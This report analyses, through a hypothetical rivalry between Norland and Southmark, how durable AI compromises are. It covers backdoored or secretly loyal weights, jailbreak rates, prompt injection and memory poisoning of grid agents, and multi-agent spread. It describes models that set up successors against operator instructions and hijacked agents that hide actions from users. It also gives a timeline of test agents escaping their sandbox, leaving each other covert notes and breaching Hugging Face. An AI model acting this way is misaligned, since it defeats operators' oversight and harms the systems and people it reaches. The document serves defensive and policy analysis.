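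Even then, traits passed from model to model this way don't seem to grow stronger. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through a chain of models in which each student taught the next. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer might well notice.

A model that does research could influence its successor more directly. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested models in scenarios where they helped to build a successor. Unmodified models left control of it with the operator 96 per cent of the time. Models trained to identify with something that a successor could share set it up as a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions, and they usually trained their own self-conception into it. These were test scenarios, and nobody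 had made the models loyal to an outsider, but the results show that a disposition trained into one model can affect how it builds the next, whether or not the training data carries hidden signals.

Norland's company would therefore need to check every model that the altered one helped build. This is much easier if the company has recorded which model generated each piece of training data, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. It would also have to review any code, filters and tests that the altered model wrote, since a successor may have passed tests that the altered model designed. If no recent model is trustworthy, the last clean copy may be a generation old. The company would then have to give up its best product, and might be tempted to believe that the newer model was probably fine.

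### The owner's advantages and the insider's

The company has some advantages over the intruder. Kwon and colleagues stress that a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which narrows the search. A limited number of governments and executives have both the means and a motive, and testers can check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable people. The intruder also needs some way to confirm that the change worked, and the company might discover the same test. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work, since an intruder is unlikely to have corrupted them all. This would be difficult for Norland, which has only one developer and might have to rely on foreign models, possibly including Southmark's.

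An insider working for a foreign state could defeat many of these defences. Insiders know what the company does and doesn't monitor, and they may learn which possible beneficiaries are on the testers' list. A senior manager can override security rules or give a plausible reason for unusual access. An attacker could also target the monitoring system, and Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. If the company catches one agent, the state can recruit another. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of this kind and rate insider attacks as moderately likely, but these are judgements, not measured rates.

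The company's advantages are greatest once it suspects something. It can then freeze the logs, bring in outside investigators, concentrate on a few likely beneficiaries and spend far more on the search than it would on a routine check. Until then, an insider who knows the routine checks probably has the advantage. The company can reduce it by requiring several people to approve each release and by keeping some records and checkpoints where no single employee can change them.

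### Why a warning usually does more than a strike

Whether this kind of compromise lasts depends mainly on whether the owner knows about it and still has a clean copy of the model. If so, the owner can take the altered model offline and return to the clean one, though repeating the lost training and checking the successors may take months. An owner that doesn't know about the compromise has no reason to load a backup, even a perfect one.

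The same is true after a strike. If Southmark's hackers disable the data centre without explaining why, the company's engineers will restore the service from their latest backup, which probably contains the altered model. The earlier calculation assumed that a strike would remove 80 per cent of the danger while the company was unaware of the tampering. That looks much too high for an attack that only interrupts the service. With the other numbers unchanged, a strike would have to remove at least 39 per cent of the danger to be worth its cost of 5. If the danger is spread evenly over a year and the altered model is back within a week, the strike removes about 2 per cent and averts a loss of about 0.25.

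A strike could do better by destroying every copy of the model, but that would include the clean ones. It might also erase the logs that the company needs to date the intrusion. While the company looked for Southmark's hackers, it might miss the intruder who altered the model.

A warning is a much less drastic step, and the company can act on it without trusting Southmark. If Southmark's spies have learned of a swap, they can suggest that the company compare the hash of the model it is serving with the hash of the one it approved. The company can do this in minutes with its own records. If the spies know a trigger or which batch of data is poisoned, the company can test that too. A vague warning about the model's loyalty would be much harder to confirm, and Norland might reasonably suspect a trick to make it shut down a good product.

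Warning the company helps less if there is no clean copy of the model. The company can still switch the model off, but Norland might refuse to manage without it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend precautions for running a model that its owner can't fully trust, including constant monitoring, narrow tasks and isolation from other systems. Southmark could reasonably ask Norland to disconnect the model from the grid until Norland had a replacement. If Norland refused even that, Southmark would have more reason to consider force, but an owner determined to keep running a suspect model would reload it after a strike.

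Southmark also has to decide whom to warn, because an insider who heard of the warning could destroy the logs and the last clean checkpoints. It would do better to tell Norland's government and the company separately, and to ask them to secure the backups before anyone investigates.

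## How long does a jailbreak of a deployed model last?

Unlike covert fine-tuning, a jailbreak doesn't change the Norland company's weights or affect other customers' sessions, so the company doesn't need to restore a checkpoint. It also doesn't need to search for a stolen copy.

People nevertheless call some jailbreaks persistent. They may mean that one method works for a wide range of forbidden requests (a "universal jailbreak"), so the intruder doesn't need a new one for each question. They may mean that the method keeps circulating online, so closing one account doesn't end its use. Or they may mean that the owner can't patch it. Only the last kind is a durable compromise in the sense used here, and whether the owner can patch a jailbreak depends mostly on who runs the model.

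### What the owner of a hosted model can do

Every request to a hosted model passes through the owner's machines, so the owner can intervene at several points, for example by training a filter to recognise and block the jailbreak. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts against it and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A stricter filter usually blocks some honest customers too.

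The company can ban the intruder's accounts within minutes of identifying them. But an organised group can replace them within hours, as the distillation campaigns against Anthropic showed. Identity checks make replacements more expensive, although an intelligence service can probably supply convincing identity documents.

The company can also offer fewer features or reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Finally, the company can withdraw the model altogether, which ends every jailbreak of it at once, along with all legitimate use.

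None of these measures takes back an answer that the model has already given.

### When the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) points out that developers can't patch a jailbreak if they no longer host the weights. The jailbreak therefore works for as long as people keep copies of the weights, though anyone who has trained the refusals away, as a thief can, won't need a jailbreak.

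But this lasting danger comes from the developer's decision to publish the weights, not from an intruder. Everyone who downloads them has the access the developer meant to give. If Southmark objects, its complaint is about that decision or about a particular person who misuses the model. Striking the developer's data centre would be pointless in either case.

Safeguards on hosted models still give defenders some time. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning that AI can do something dangerous and malicious users getting cheap access to it. Southmark could use that period to repair its grid, as it could after a theft.

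### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers out of leading models. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system tested, and the jailbroken answers are nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

Some systems have become harder to jailbreak. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different companies, so the difference may not show how one product improved.

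The figure also comes from one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of harmful requests, and simple, widely known methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these results, Xander Davies attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment in safeguards.

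Anthropic has published more detailed figures for its own filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Paid testers tried to defeat each of four versions by getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

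| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The four jailbreaks that fully defeated the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one that defeated the second version took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version. In a month's trial on real traffic, it would have blocked about one request in 2,000.

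The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version were no better than the one before it, the testers would have had about an even chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak. If it were no better than the previous generation, the chance would have been about 12 per cent. The zeros are also less reassuring because experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper's authors all work at Anthropic. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be a poorer measure of how safe a model is.

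A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science exam with and without each of two jailbreaks that had worked against the older filters. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one jailbreak and 32 per cent with the other. A thief who retrains stolen weights can often avoid most of this loss.

These studies measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, but Southmark also needs to know how long it keeps working. Suppose an attacker needs F hours to find a jailbreak and the owner needs C hours to notice and close it, after which the attacker starts again. The attacker then has a working jailbreak C/(F + C) of the time. If F is 7 and the owner takes two weeks, that share is 98 per cent. If the owner takes one day, it is still 77 per cent. If finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours and closing it takes one day, the share falls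 to 19 per cent.

So a patient attacker might nearly always have some way in, even though no single jailbreak lasts long. The formula is crude, since it ignores account bans and assumes the company notices every jailbreak. A state that saved a jailbreak until it was needed could keep it for months, because the company can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't seen.

This is probably the best argument for treating jailbreaks as a lasting danger. But it applies to every hosted model that AISI has tested, and it already applied to the Norland model when Southmark was still willing to tolerate that model. Southmark may learn from a new jailbreak that it had trusted the safeguards too much, but the jailbreak doesn't make the model much easier to break than it was the week before.

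### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented misuse of a hosted model by a state. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group's targets, about 30 in several countries, included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

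The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, which they split into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

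Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. Ten days is a fair measure of how quickly an owner can act once it knows about an attack, but the attackers had been using the model for longer, and Anthropic doesn't say how much longer.

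When the account appeared, some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others look for the same intruders. They also questioned whether AI had done so much of the work. The attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is Anthropic's own, as is the attribution to China. The company argues in the same document that defenders should use AI such as Claude, which gives it a commercial interest in the story. Outsiders can be fairly confident that someone misused Claude for hacking, but less confident about how much difference Claude made.

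The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but did not undo everything it had gained from them. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams for longer operations. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude had created a hidden user account in a victim's database, and only the victim could remove that account. If a threatened government had bombed Anthropic's servers on the day of the detection, it would have stopped the misuse at most ten days earlier than the bans did and left the intruders inside those networks.

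### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A second case shows how quickly an owner can withdraw a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

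Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by the following evening it had cut off all customers' access to both models.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it understood the reason to be a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, said such a finding shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all releases of leading models.

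*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of the next two and a half weeks. The company's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

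The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the US commerce secretary confirmed this (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

An owner can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in about a day. No one can do that with stolen or published weights, and a strike could hardly be much faster once planning time is included. However, the order in this case came from the owner's own government, which could legally enforce it, while Southmark can only ask Norland to act. The case also doesn't show that withdrawal made anyone much safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have done the same work with its other models, which stayed online.

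### When a jailbreak could still matter to a rival

With the numbers used earlier, Southmark faces an expected loss of 16 (0.8 × 0.2 × 100) from an uncontained compromise and a loss of 5 from a strike. Even a strike certain to work would therefore be worthwhile only if the company's own measures, such as closing accounts and updating its filters, removed less than about 69 per cent of the danger.

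That could happen if the company refused to act. Suppose Southmark sends Norland the names of the intruder's accounts and records of the attacks, and the accounts stay open. Norland may not believe the evidence, may not want to lose the income, or may be happy to see its rival's grid under attack. Whatever the reason, it could end the danger the same day and has decided not to. The danger that began with the jailbreak now continues because of that decision, so Southmark's complaint is now about Norland's own conduct, much as it would be if Norland had removed the safeguards itself.

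This matters in practice because Norland, unlike a thief, can be pressured. The escrow that did little good against theft would work better here. Norland could agree to forfeit money whenever it failed to close a reported jailbreak within a day.

A refusal might also reflect an honest disagreement. Anthropic and its own government looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it justified a recall, and two old rivals would find it harder to agree. Norland might suspect that Southmark was exaggerating a minor flaw to get a useful product taken offline.

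An agreed scale of severity would help with this. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, which is very close to what Southmark fears. The company promises to start work on countermeasures to a jailbreak of that class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Norland and Southmark could agree beforehand on a score at which the company would withdraw its model until it had a fix.

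The case is harder when a single session is enough for a catastrophe. If the model gives the intruder a complete plan for blacking out Southmark, closing the account an hour later won't help. A strike an hour later would be just as useless, because the intruder already has the plan and no longer needs the model.

Southmark could prevent the harm only by acting before or during the session. If Southmark knows which account the intruder will use, the company can close that account in minutes. If Southmark knows only that the attack is coming tonight, the company can take the model offline until morning. Disabling the data centre by force would help only if Norland couldn't be reached in time or refused to help, and if the attack needed the model to keep running until the damage was done.

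## Can hijacked agents be stopped before they do lasting harm?

Prompt injection leaves less time between the compromise and the harm than a jailbreak does, because the agent itself acts on the intruder's instructions, with the permissions its honest user gave it. After a jailbreak, the intruder still has to use the answer they obtained. Even if the owner ends a hijack within minutes, the harm may already be done.

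### Why a model follows the wrong instructions

Most software keeps commands separate from data. An email program can display a message that reads "delete every file" without deleting anything. But a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document it opens as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow the user's instructions over any in a document. This is a learned tendency, and a cleverly written document can sometimes overcome it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

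Anthropic counts every page, embedded document and advertisement that a web-browsing agent encounters as a possible route for attack. A single hostile text can hijack any agent that reads it. The danger is greatest if the agent can both read private data and take actions.

### One hijack, step by step

Suppose Norland's grid operator has an agent that reads suppliers' bulletins each morning, adjusts equipment and sends the duty engineer a summary. The foreign intelligence service breaks into a supplier's website and adds a paragraph to a bulletin about transformers. The paragraph looks like one of the grid operator's own procedures. It tells the agent to turn off the cooling on the transformers that feed the border town in Southmark and to leave this out of the summary.

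Norland could stop the attack at several points:

1. The agent downloads the bulletin. A filter could flag the paragraph before the model sees it.
2. The model reads the paragraph. If its training holds, it ignores the instruction and tells the engineer about it.
3. The agent asks the control system to turn off the cooling. A separate program could refuse, or wait for an engineer's approval.
4. The cooling stops and the transformers heat up. An automatic cut-out could disconnect them, which would black out the town for a while but save the equipment.
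5. If there is no cut-out, the engineer has perhaps 40 minutes to notice the temperature and turn the cooling back on.
6. The transformers burn out. Norland can still remove the intruder's instructions from the agent, but it now needs new transformers, which may take a year or more to arrive.

Norland's engineer can't count on the agent's summary for a warning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a hostile marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Users can often look up what an agent did, but the logs are usually too long and complicated to check properly. The engineer would do better to watch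 a thermometer that the agent can't control.

### How often injections succeed

The competition attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But they still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. One template told the agent that it was in a simulation and, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

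The participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. A state might come closer to these conditions than most attackers, because it could buy the same agent and practise on it many times in private before attacking Norland.

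Newer models do considerably better. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the competition. Attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 0.2 per cent of cases and within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5 per cent of cases. The two companies used different sets of attacks, so their figures aren't comparable. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 20.0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's set and 27.0 per cent on OpenAI's.

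Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance, an intruder who planted 500 hostile documents would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak spots. By the same formula, 15 attempts would have a 3.0 per cent chance of at least one success, but Anthropic measured 2.0 per cent. Each attempt also gives the owner another chance to notice the attack. But in Anthropic's programming tests, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, although fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts worked.

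Extra checks around the model help a good deal. Anthropic uses one program to inspect incoming material for planted instructions and another to block dangerous actions, much like the filter and the permission check in the Norland example. In tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without these checks and 0.08 per cent with them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product.

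### When the hijack outlives the session

An agent normally starts each task with a fresh context, so a hijack ends with the session unless something carries the hostile text forward. A large and growing number of agents have a memory that can do this. It is a store of notes from past work that software searches at the start of each new task. If the agent records the false cooling procedure as a fact about how the grid operator works, it may follow the procedure again next month, long after the supplier has repaired its website.

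In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They added one piece of hostile text to the first task in a series, then let the agent carry on with ordinary work. They tested five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15 to 46 per cent of the series, depending on the memory system. When another AI had first tuned the text to the memory system, the range was 30 to 71 per cent.

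The delay can mislead the owner. With one memory system, the tuned text worked immediately in only 4 per cent of the series but took effect later in 30 per cent. An engineer who watched the agent read the bulletin and do nothing unusual might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. According to *Hidden in Memory* (2026), this kind of attack needs no harmful action at first, only a note that can later influence how the agent handles files, code or tools. A program that blocks dangerous actions may therefore have nothing to block on the day of the attack.

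Hostile text can also multiply in an agent's memory. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may then write a new note that describes what it did and repeats the instruction. Yang and colleagues found that when tuned text resurfaced in a later task, at least some of it came from such copies in 37 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original note would therefore often not be enough to remove the instruction.

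These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-defended agent. Luna is weak against injections, failing 43.9 per cent of the time within 15 attempts on Anthropic's benchmark, compared with 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Hostile notes also have less effect when the memory already holds ordinary ones. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack influenced at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and with one memory system it had no effect. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences built for ordinary injections only partly cover attacks on memory.

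### How a hijack reaches other agents

The simplest way to hijack many agents is to give them all the same altered document. If 40 substations each have an agent that reads the supplier's bulletins, one altered bulletin could affect all 40 on the same morning without the agents contacting each other.

Agents can also pass hostile text on through messages and shared files. Suppose Norland's grid operator has two groups of agents, one for office work and one for maintenance. By passing on the text, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.6 others in its own group and 0.5 in the other group. Within one group the outbreak would die out, since 100 hijacked agents would hijack 60 more, and those 60 only 36. Across both groups, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 1.1 others. After ten rounds, the newest wave would be about 2.6 times as large as the first, unless the intruder had begun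 to run out of agents to hijack. Blocking messages between the groups would bring the average back down to 0.6.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar example with two groups. The growth factor starts at 1.092 and falls to 0.381 once operators isolate the agents and control what they store. The inputs are assumed, so the example shows only that separate groups that each seem safe can sustain an outbreak together. Researchers have built self-spreading attacks of this kind in laboratories, but the paper reports finding no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of someone planting hidden instructions across many agents and then triggering them to cause widespread destruction.

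Some models have also become less likely to follow instructions from strangers. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the board to get the models to comply, so the 52 per cent rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary use. When designing such tests, OpenAI drew on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although no outsider had hijacked those agents.

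### Keeping instructions and data apart

A developer can build the agent so that hostile text can't direct its actions, rather than training a model to resist such text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a set of rules.

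If the duty engineer asks for a list of transformers due for inspection, the plan is to fetch the bulletins, extract the names and write the list. No step involves the cooling, and nothing in a bulletin can add a step that does.

CaMeL made the agent moderately less useful, completing 77 per cent of a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the protection. Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it often can't know the next step until it has seen the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the agent plan for the possible outcomes and kept at most 57 per cent of the leading models' performance. They also found that an attacker could still alter the screen's contents to push the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

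False information remains a problem for any such design. If the engineer asks the agent to set each transformer to the temperature limit in its bulletin, the intruder only has to change the number. The agent would then do exactly what the engineer had asked, with a disastrous result. Preventing this requires a limit built into the equipment or an engineer who knows the number is absurd.

An easier precaution is to require a person's approval for risky actions. OpenAI tested such a rule in simulated workplaces, and it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Those tests used confusing tasks, not a hostile intruder. The rule was only an instruction to the model, and injected text might cause the model to ignore it. Norland would be safer if the control system blocked any order to turn off the cooling until an engineer confirmed it.

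### Repairing the flaw takes longer than stopping the agent

A case from 2025 shows how long an owner may need to fix an underlying weakness. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak private data it could reach. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Copilot would read the email while answering an unrelated question, follow the instructions hidden in it and put confidential information into a web address that the victim's browser then opened automatically.

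Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Aim Labs published its account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, in June. Microsoft said it knew of no customer who had suffered an attack. Because Microsoft ran the service, it could fix the flaw for everyone at once without asking customers to install anything.

An owner can switch off a hijacked agent, or take away its riskiest permissions, long before finding a proper repair, so a power grid need not stay exposed for four months. On the day it learned of the problem, Norland could go back to having engineers read the bulletins. Cost is the more likely obstacle, especially if Norland has dismissed the engineers who used to do the work.

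### Containing a hijacked agent

Once Norland notices the hijack, it has several ways to contain it, and each leaves something behind.

| Measure | What it ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Its further decisions | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs, other hijacked agents |
| Revoke its passwords and keys | Use of its accounts, even by someone who copied the passwords | New accounts that it created for the intruder |
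| Cut its network access | Leaks and messages to other agents | Data and messages already sent |
| Clear its memory | Hostile notes stored there | Copies in shared files or other agents' memories |
| Restore files and settings from a backup | Changes made since the backup | Hostile text older than the backup, damaged equipment |

The first three measures can take minutes if Norland has prepared for them. Clearing the memory can wait until engineers have copied it, because it may be the best record of what the intruder did. Restoring a backup has to wait until they have found the source of the hijack. Otherwise the restored agent will read the same bulletin the next morning and be hijacked again.

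Backups can also fail if the hijacked agents have permission to change them, as in a scenario in *Compositional Threat Analysis*. As with altered weights, Norland would need at least one backup that the intruder couldn't reach. It would also have to check plug-ins, start-up instructions and shared documents, since replacing the model doesn't remove instructions stored elsewhere.

None of this recovers data the intruder has already copied. If the agent sent out a map of the grid's weak points, Norland and Southmark have to repair them. People can also carry out the agent's orders after Norland has stopped it. A repair crew that received a convincing email telling it to open a valve will still do so unless somebody phones the crew.

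The fastest actions aren't always the most harmful. Opening a circuit breaker blacks out a town at once, but an engineer may be able to close it again within the hour. Turning off a transformer's cooling has no visible effect for some time, but then the transformer is destroyed. An owner could therefore let an agent take quick actions alone if they are easy to reverse, and require a delay and a human check for actions that are hard to reverse.

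### Agents connected to weapons or power stations

Linked systems leave less time for such checks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave people little slack to detect and correct errors. Jackson expects fast, unpredictable agents to make such accidents more common. He writes mainly about accidents, but an intruder could exploit the same lack of slack.

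Suppose Norland's army uses agents to direct armed drones, and a hijacked agent sends several towards a power station in Southmark, 12 minutes away. Norland's officers may be trying to recall the drones, but Southmark can't wait to find out whether they succeed. It can shoot the drones down or jam their radio links. If its hackers can reach the server directing the drones, they can disable that too. All of this is defence against an attack already in progress, and Southmark can do it without first finding out whether the order came from an intruder or a Norland general.

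Destroying the company's data centre would not stop the drones if they already have their targets, because they would fly on without the model. It would also cut off every other agent that uses the model, perhaps including agents in Norland's hospitals and those its officers need to recall the drones. If the drones do need the model to guide them, interrupting the service could save the power station. But a 15-minute outage would be enough, so even then the emergency gives Southmark no reason to demolish the building or erase the weights.

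Once the attack is over, Southmark would need a separate reason, based on future danger, to attack Norland's AI programme. Suppose that reconnecting the agents to the drones without repairs would create a 20 per cent chance of a second attack, which would do Southmark 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 20 units. If Norland disconnects the agents and this removes 95 per cent of the danger, the expected harm falls to 1 unit, and a strike that would itself do Southmark 5 units of harm can't be worthwhile.

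If Norland refuses to disconnect the agents, a strike would be worthwhile if it removed more than a quarter of the danger. An attack on the company's data centre might not remove even that much, because the army could load a backup or connect another model to the same drones. The danger comes from the link between the agents and the weapons, so a strike that left the link intact would probably do little good. Southmark's dispute would by then be with Norland itself, as it would be if Norland refused to fix a jailbreak.

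## Could a threatened party tell what had happened in time?

Southmark can shoot down a drone without knowing who sent it. But before it acts against Norland's AI programme, it needs to know whether Norland ordered the attack, an intruder caused it, or the agents acted against everybody's wishes. A strike on the wrong party would leave the danger in place and give Southmark a second enemy.

### What each explanation would leave behind

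Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers that control Southmark's grid. Southmark's engineers can read their logs, which record the agent's commands, the passwords it used and the addresses its traffic came from. The pace of the attack alone may show that an AI was at work, but identifying who was behind it is much harder. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the operator in a July 2026 attack used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

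At least six explanations could fit the same logs, and investigators need different evidence to recognise each one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this point about two of them, a model with altered weights and a clean model hijacked through its inputs, which can take exactly the same actions.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Who holds the evidence |
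|---|---|---|
| Norland ordered the attack | Instructions from officials or staff | Norland |
| A customer jailbroke the model | The customer's prompts and account records | The company |
| Someone hijacked the agent | Hostile text in what the agent read or remembered | Whoever runs the agent |
| Someone altered the weights | A file that doesn't match the approved one, or poisoned training data | The company |
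| A thief ran a stolen copy | Signs of an earlier theft, and no matching activity on the company's machines | The company and the thief |
| The agent acted against its owner's wishes | A full transcript with neither an order nor hostile text | The company |

Nearly all of this evidence is in Norland, and some of it is ambiguous. If a thief used a stolen copy, the company's records would contain no trace of the attack. The same would be true if Norland ordered the attack and then deleted the records of it, and might be true if Norland gave the order by word of mouth.

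Some checks, such as comparing hashes, take minutes. Searching the training data for poisoned examples takes far longer, as does working out what an agent did over several days and why.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It kept the agents off the internet, except for a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages.

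The main events, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, were these:

- 8 to 26 May: Agents in earlier training runs, stuck on tasks they couldn't complete, began leaving each other notes on the package server. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.
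- 4 to 7 July: The agents' traffic put the server out of action. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it, closed the weakness they had used and resumed its hacking tests.
- 8 to 10 July: Agents found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet. One then found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access across several groups of servers. They copied private data and code until Hugging Face cut them off.
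- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert about its own package server. Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.
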